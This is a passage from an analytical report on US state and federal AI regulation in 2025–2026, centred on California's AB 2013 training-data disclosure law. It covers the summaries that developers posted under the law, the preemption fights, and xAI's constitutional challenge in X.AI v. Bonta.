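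The other nine bills had little to do with training data. New Mexico's HB 60 would have required developers of high-risk AI to assess its impact and use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Steve Wimmer, the Coalition's technical and policy adviser, testified for it in Santa Fe, and the committee approved it 5 to 1, but it did not become law. Virginia legislators passed a similar bill, HB 2094, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione replaced the broad bill the Coalition supported with a much narrower one, which became law.

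Four of the eleven bills were from Nebraska, where state senators introduced them at the request of Governor Jim Pillen, a Republican. They dealt with phones in schools, parental consent for social media, addictive design, and computer-generated child pornography. The first two have little to do with AI. The Coalition said it was "working with legislators" on all eleven, but in Nebraska it was supporting a package the governor had already put together.

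The coalition's testimony in Sacramento shows the same shift. CalMatters' *The Transparency Coalition.AI (TCAI)* lists testimony on eight bills at nine hearings between April 2025 and July 2026. The 2025 bills concerned automated decisions, human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, personal information in high-risk systems, and AI technology more generally. The 2026 bills concerned digital replicas of people, companion chatbots, and AI in mental health care. None of the eight was a training-data disclosure bill. By the time the coalition published its count of 2025's state AI laws (73, in 27 states), it described its purpose as protecting "children, consumers, and democracy".

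Chatbots were a sensible choice for a group that wanted to get laws passed. A parent whose child has been harmed is a more persuasive witness than a software executive talking about datasets. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). By mid-year, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control had enacted laws on them or something similar. In September, Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. In October, Hochul signed one banning a dozen kinds of "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press, 2026).

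Outside audits of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, became another of the Coalition's causes. In the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published on October 28, 2026, Bruce Barcott singled out Virginia, Illinois and California. Their laws differ a good deal:

- Virginia's HB 797 orders a legislative commission to study how the state might license AI auditors, and to recommend a bill.
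- Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) gives 2028 as the starting date.
- California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI.

Only the Illinois law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. Barcott wrote that the Coalition's staff gave input on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified for the two California bills. CalMatters lists nine hearings, none of them on either California bill, but its record depends on matching different spellings of the group's name and may have gaps.

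In their first months, Eleveld and Jaisimha had talked about auditing training data. The new audits instead check whether a developer follows its safety procedures and obeys the law. An Illinois auditor could in principle find that a company's training-data summary was false, but SB 315 is about catastrophic risks, so copyright and privacy are unlikely to be priorities.

### The attempts at federal preemption

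All this work depends on states being free to regulate AI. Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption, and the technology industry has pressed it to do so.

The first serious attempt at federal preemption came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The bill contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. It would probably have made AB 2013 unenforceable before the law took effect. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and on July 1 the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

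Before this fight started, the Coalition had argued in its February 2025 update that state lawmakers were taking the lead because Congress was inactive and President Trump had withdrawn the previous administration's guidance. But the Coalition had spent about half a million dollars in 2024, so it can only have been a minor voice beside forty attorneys general.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn to pass it through the annual defence bill, but failed. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order served mainly as a threat of lawsuits and lost federal money. Days later, Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's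 *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a national policy framework that recommended preempting state AI laws, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). The following month, Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) counted three failed attempts at preemption in Congress, through the budget bill, the defence bill and separate legislation. States had already signed 25 AI laws that year. In June, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings.

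The courts threatened state laws more than Congress did. *AI State Legislation* reported that in April 2026 a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI Act, the model for New Mexico's HB 60, about two months before the Colorado law was due to take effect.

The Coalition responded to the federal pressure mostly by continuing its campaign, and its witnesses returned to Sacramento in April and July 2026. It does not seem to object to federal rules as such, since Barcott expected auditors to check compliance with state law "and eventually federal law".

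### One national rule or fifty

Industry argues for preemption on the grounds that developers sell the same product everywhere and cannot sensibly build it to fifty specifications. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) advises companies to plan for "50 different regulatory frameworks" because preemption is unlikely soon. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, argues that rules written for the largest developers may suit those developers but also burden the small companies that build on their models.

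Counting bills exaggerates the problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) tracked the state bills most likely to affect companies and found that only about 9 percent became law in 2025. Most of those laws concerned the government's own use of AI or state investment.

The industry's argument against a patchwork of state laws is also weaker for training data than for most other subjects. A developer can write one summary and post it once, and if New York's bill became law, a summary written for AB 2013 would satisfy nearly all of it. Shavers presented the Washington bills as a way to "ensure consistency and clarity for developers operating across state lines". But within two weeks of its first hearing, HB 1168 covered different topics from AB 2013 and defined a developer differently. Legislators made those changes partly to please industry, though each such concession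 adds to the patchwork. Chatbot laws are harder for the states to defend, because conflicting rules could force a company to change the product itself.

The states justify acting on AI by pointing out that Congress has put nothing in place, though Levy reports that governors accept that Washington, D.C. has greater power to deal with AI's dangers. Both parties support state action, as the fourteen states with new chatbot laws show. Jones (2026) reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, also found bipartisan interest in its survey of state AI bills.

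Members of Congress have also proposed disclosure rules. In March 2026 a bipartisan group introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, which would make developers of large language models disclose how they train, test and monitor their models, and the models' purposes and risks. In September four senators, Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford, announced another bill. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce that bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026. A federal law enforced by the Commission could do more than AB 2013, but if it preempted state law, it could also replace AB 2013's twelve topics with fewer.

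## AB 2013 in force and in court, 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries of their training data when AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Elon Musk's xAI had posted one on December 30, the day after it sued to stop the law, but it was easy to miss. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026) notes in a court brief that the summary is on pages 10 and 11 of xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a policy document about catastrophic and other serious risks. Two weeks after the law took effect, Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reported no summaries from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

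### What the developers posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has fewer than 300 words and covers all the company's public systems together. It gives the amount of data in tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or similar small pieces of images and sound.

| Topic in AB 2013 | OpenAI's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, trainers and researchers | Vague: no source named |
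| How the data serves the system's purpose | Helps systems understand language and the world | Vague |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | Answered broadly |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Answered broadly |
| Copyright, trademark, patent or public domain | Some "may be protected by copyright", some is in the public domain | Vague |
| Purchased or licensed | Partners provide access to some data | Omitted: no mention of buying or licensing |
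| Personal information | Some data "may include" it | Vague |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data "may include" it | Vague |
| Cleaning and its purpose | "A variety of techniques", for performance and accuracy | Answered broadly |
| Collection period | From about 2018, still continuing | Answered |
| Date of first use | 2021 | Answered, with one year for everything |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Answered |

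OpenAI almost certainly knows whether its data includes copyrighted material, because it has announced licences with the Associated Press and other publishers. Under the final wording of AB 2013, it could have disclosed that the data included such material without conceding that it needed permission to use it. Perhaps OpenAI's lawyers did not want to give copyright plaintiffs an admission they could quote.

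An illustrator can learn from the page that OpenAI trains on images and has collected data since about 2018. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests that a summary may give an artist a dataset source and a collection period to check, but OpenAI provides only the period. A hospital choosing a chatbot can't find out whether OpenAI used medical journals. A buyer who must avoid products built on personal information learns a little more, because the statement that the data "may include" it is reason enough to ask the supplier for a proper answer.

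Anthropic's document is longer and covers the topics one by one. In it, Anthropic discloses that it runs a general-purpose web crawler and that the data the crawler collects "incidentally" includes personal information. But Goodwin found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI identified a specific dataset.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of compliance. The closest thing is Johnston's critique, *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, which compares Anthropic's summary with the statute. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, classified all of the summary as AI-generated. AB 2013 doesn't forbid AI-generated summaries, and Johnston's objections to the content matter more.

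Anthropic gave the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion. For collection dates, Anthropic referred readers to its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models. Johnston found no collection dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest public model, and no dates of first use in the card or the summary. The summary also did not specifically mention the pirated books revealed in litigation or Anthropic's project to buy and scan printed books. Johnston acknowledged that Anthropic might count scanned books as data from commercial suppliers. The missing dates are harder to excuse because AB 2013 expressly requires them. Still, Johnston thought Anthropic's summary might be better than OpenAI's or xAI's.

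The same companies have disclosed more in Europe, where they fill in a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one named model and its later releases. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives the amount of data in ranges: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. xAI also states that its crawler collected data from January 2024 to June 2026, that it has licences from rightsholders for text and images, and that it trains on users' conversations with Grok.

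xAI gave definite answers where the European form has tick boxes, but vague ones where it leaves space for written answers. Under the heading for the most relevant domain names, for instance, it listed only kinds of site, such as "patent and technical databases". Oakland Privacy had warned in 2024 that without a set format, companies might post summaries that only an engineer could understand, but the summaries are easy to read and contain very little information.

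### Enforcement

California would have to enforce AB 2013 through its Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. The attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to post a proper summary and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. AB 2013 doesn't specify whether a court should count violations by system, by day or by user, so the total could vary enormously. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also bring these cases. Private people can sue only if they lost money or property because of the violation, which would be hard for an artist complaining about a vague summary to show.

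In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) wrote in January that the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement. No enforcement case appears to have become public since. The state has also declined to promise not to act against xAI, so developers still don't know whether a page like OpenAI's satisfies the law.

The state may have a tactical reason to wait. To punish a developer for a thin summary, it would have to argue that AB 2013 requires much more detail, and that argument would help xAI portray the law as burdensome.

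### X.AI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court on December 29, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently stop the state from enforcing it against the company. On January 16 it also requested a preliminary injunction, an order that would block enforcement while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

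Judge Jesus Bernal heard the arguments on February 23 and denied the injunction on March 4, but he rejected California's argument that xAI had no standing to sue. He considered the threat of enforcement credible because xAI had disclosed some information but clearly wanted to disclose no more, and the state would not rule out enforcing the law (PPC Land, 2026).

xAI appealed on March 17 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, as case No. 26-1591. Its opening brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard the appeal on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28. They are deciding only about the preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit can continue whichever side wins.

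### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment prohibits the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. xAI argues that AB 2013 would destroy the value of its secrets by making it publish them. The outcome depends partly on whether xAI could reasonably expect the information to stay secret under the law in force when the company developed it. Sokhansanj thinks this could help xAI, since AB 2013 applies to systems released before the law existed. But Musk launched xAI only in 2023, so this applies just to its early models; it built the later ones knowing that disclosure would be required.

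Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But a company has to identify its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from what everyone in the field knows, and xAI had mostly described the AI industry in general. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. It had also conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", which is close to what Jaisimha told the Senate committee in 2024.

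xAI can still give the court specifics, under seal if necessary. Its difficulty is that other disclosures keep weakening the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, and Sokhansanj argues that the claim would become much weaker if the state accepted them as sufficient. xAI can hardly call its collection dates or the rough size of its data secret in California after publishing them in Europe. It has a better argument about the names of particular datasets and the details of how it filters them, if AB 2013 requires those at all.

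Legislators could remove much of the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets, as California's frontier-model safety law, SB 53, does. But developers might then redact the most useful information.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts apply stricter or looser tests depending on the kind of speech, and the outcome often depends on which test they use.

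| Test | What the state must show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest by narrow means; few laws pass | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| Relaxed review, from *Zauderer* (1985) | The law requires factual, uncontroversial information, reasonably relates to a substantial interest, and isn't unduly burdensome | LASST |

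The two easier tests apply only to commercial speech, which the narrowest definition limits to speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement. xAI relies on this definition and adds that it has no economic motive to publish a summary it would rather not publish. LASST answers that food companies have no economic motive to disclose saturated fat either. In its July brief, California argued that the law gives consumers facts that help them choose between AI models, which it called "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026).

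Bernal agreed with the state. He relied on *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about reports required of drug manufacturers. In that case, the court treated compulsory disclosures as commercial when they inform people about actual or potential purchases.

xAI also argued that California wanted to influence what chatbots say by exposing "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". In the extracts from the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal traces that phrase to the California Labor Federation's arguments for the bill. He found nothing in the statute itself that tries to control a model's outputs.

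He then applied intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make a useful judgment from information about datasets, and gave the example of someone checking whether a developer had used certain medical or scientific data. But he allowed that evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use, or that the law is broader than it needs to be. He therefore found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning on the speech claim, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

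AB 2013 may become harder for California to defend as the case proceeds. At the preliminary stage, xAI had to show that it would probably win, but the state must ultimately prove that the law directly advances its interest in informing consumers. The published summaries are poor evidence of that. For instance, the consumer in Bernal's example would learn nothing about medical data from OpenAI's page.

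Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen the trade-secret claim. A form like the European one might be a workable compromise, since xAI has already filled one in.

Relaxed review would spare California many of these difficulties. Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 would pass that test too, but he hesitated because the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside cases about misleading advertising. LASST points out that the Ninth Circuit already extended the test beyond deception in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019). That decision gives California a strong argument in the Ninth Circuit but wouldn't bind the Supreme Court, and Sokhansanj suspects that xAI is aiming its speech arguments at the higher courts.

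xAI's best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which Musk's social media company won in the Ninth Circuit. California had required platforms to report how their terms of service define and address hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* sets out. The court thought this would force companies to express opinions on contested subjects. Most of AB 2013 is different, because the year in which a developer first used a dataset isn't an opinion.

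xAI has concentrated on the closest parallels, the requirements to explain how the data furthers a system's purpose and why the developer cleaned it. LASST replies that the reasons developers clean data are not controversial. I think this overlooks the case of a developer that filtered its data to change a chatbot's political slant, which would have to disclose something quite controversial. OpenAI, though, covered the topic in a phrase about performance and accuracy.

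A more recent ruling looks better for California. On November 9, 2026, nine days before the xAI argument, the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Describing a company's training data is more like measuring its own emissions than predicting its financial risks. The court could also split its decision on AB 2013, blocking the two questions about purpose and leaving the factual ones in force.

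### Vagueness

xAI's third claim is that AB 2013 is too unclear for a developer to know how to obey it. It objects to the undefined terms "dataset" and "data point" and to the open-ended list of topics. Bernal replied that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He also thought the twelve topics made "high-level summary" clear enough, and that a law can be clear without giving a complete list.

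He left some questions for later, including whether data used in "development" covers more than data used in "training". He would not decide whether xAI must describe systems it licenses from others, because xAI had not alleged that it licensed any. xAI had challenged the law only as it applies to xAI, so problems other developers might face did not help its case.

xAI does have a point about the level of detail. OpenAI described its data in trillions of tokens and Anthropic in billions, and the state has told neither company whether its answer is acceptable.

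### The Coalition and the law's other defenders

Several groups filed amicus briefs, which let outsiders advise a court, supporting California in the appeal. One was the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, whose support carries some weight because it exists to defend free speech. According to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued that courts should review less strictly laws that help accurate commercial information reach the public.

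The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had endorsed AB 2013 in 2024, also planned to file a brief. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against the use of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency outsiders can't check whether the data has been removed. The argument is reasonable, but a developer could address all twelve of the law's topics without mentioning such data.

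The Coalition played a small part, joining 17 other organisations and ten individuals in supporting the brief that LASST filed on July 22. The individuals included the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. LASST's lawyers and outside counsel signed the brief, and the Coalition does not appear to have filed its own. The Coalition's entry in the list of supporters describes it as promoting AI legislation "to protect kids and families" and doesn't mention training data.

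The brief nevertheless calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label", the Coalition's favourite comparison when arguing for disclosure. LASST reports that xAI's lawyers also compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, but while arguing that the data was a trade secret.

LASST also argues that disclosure would help parents find out whether a developer trained a chatbot on datasets known to contain images of child sexual abuse. Parents could find this out only if developers named their datasets, as the Coalition asks them to do in its Data Declaration. OpenAI and Anthropic have not named theirs.
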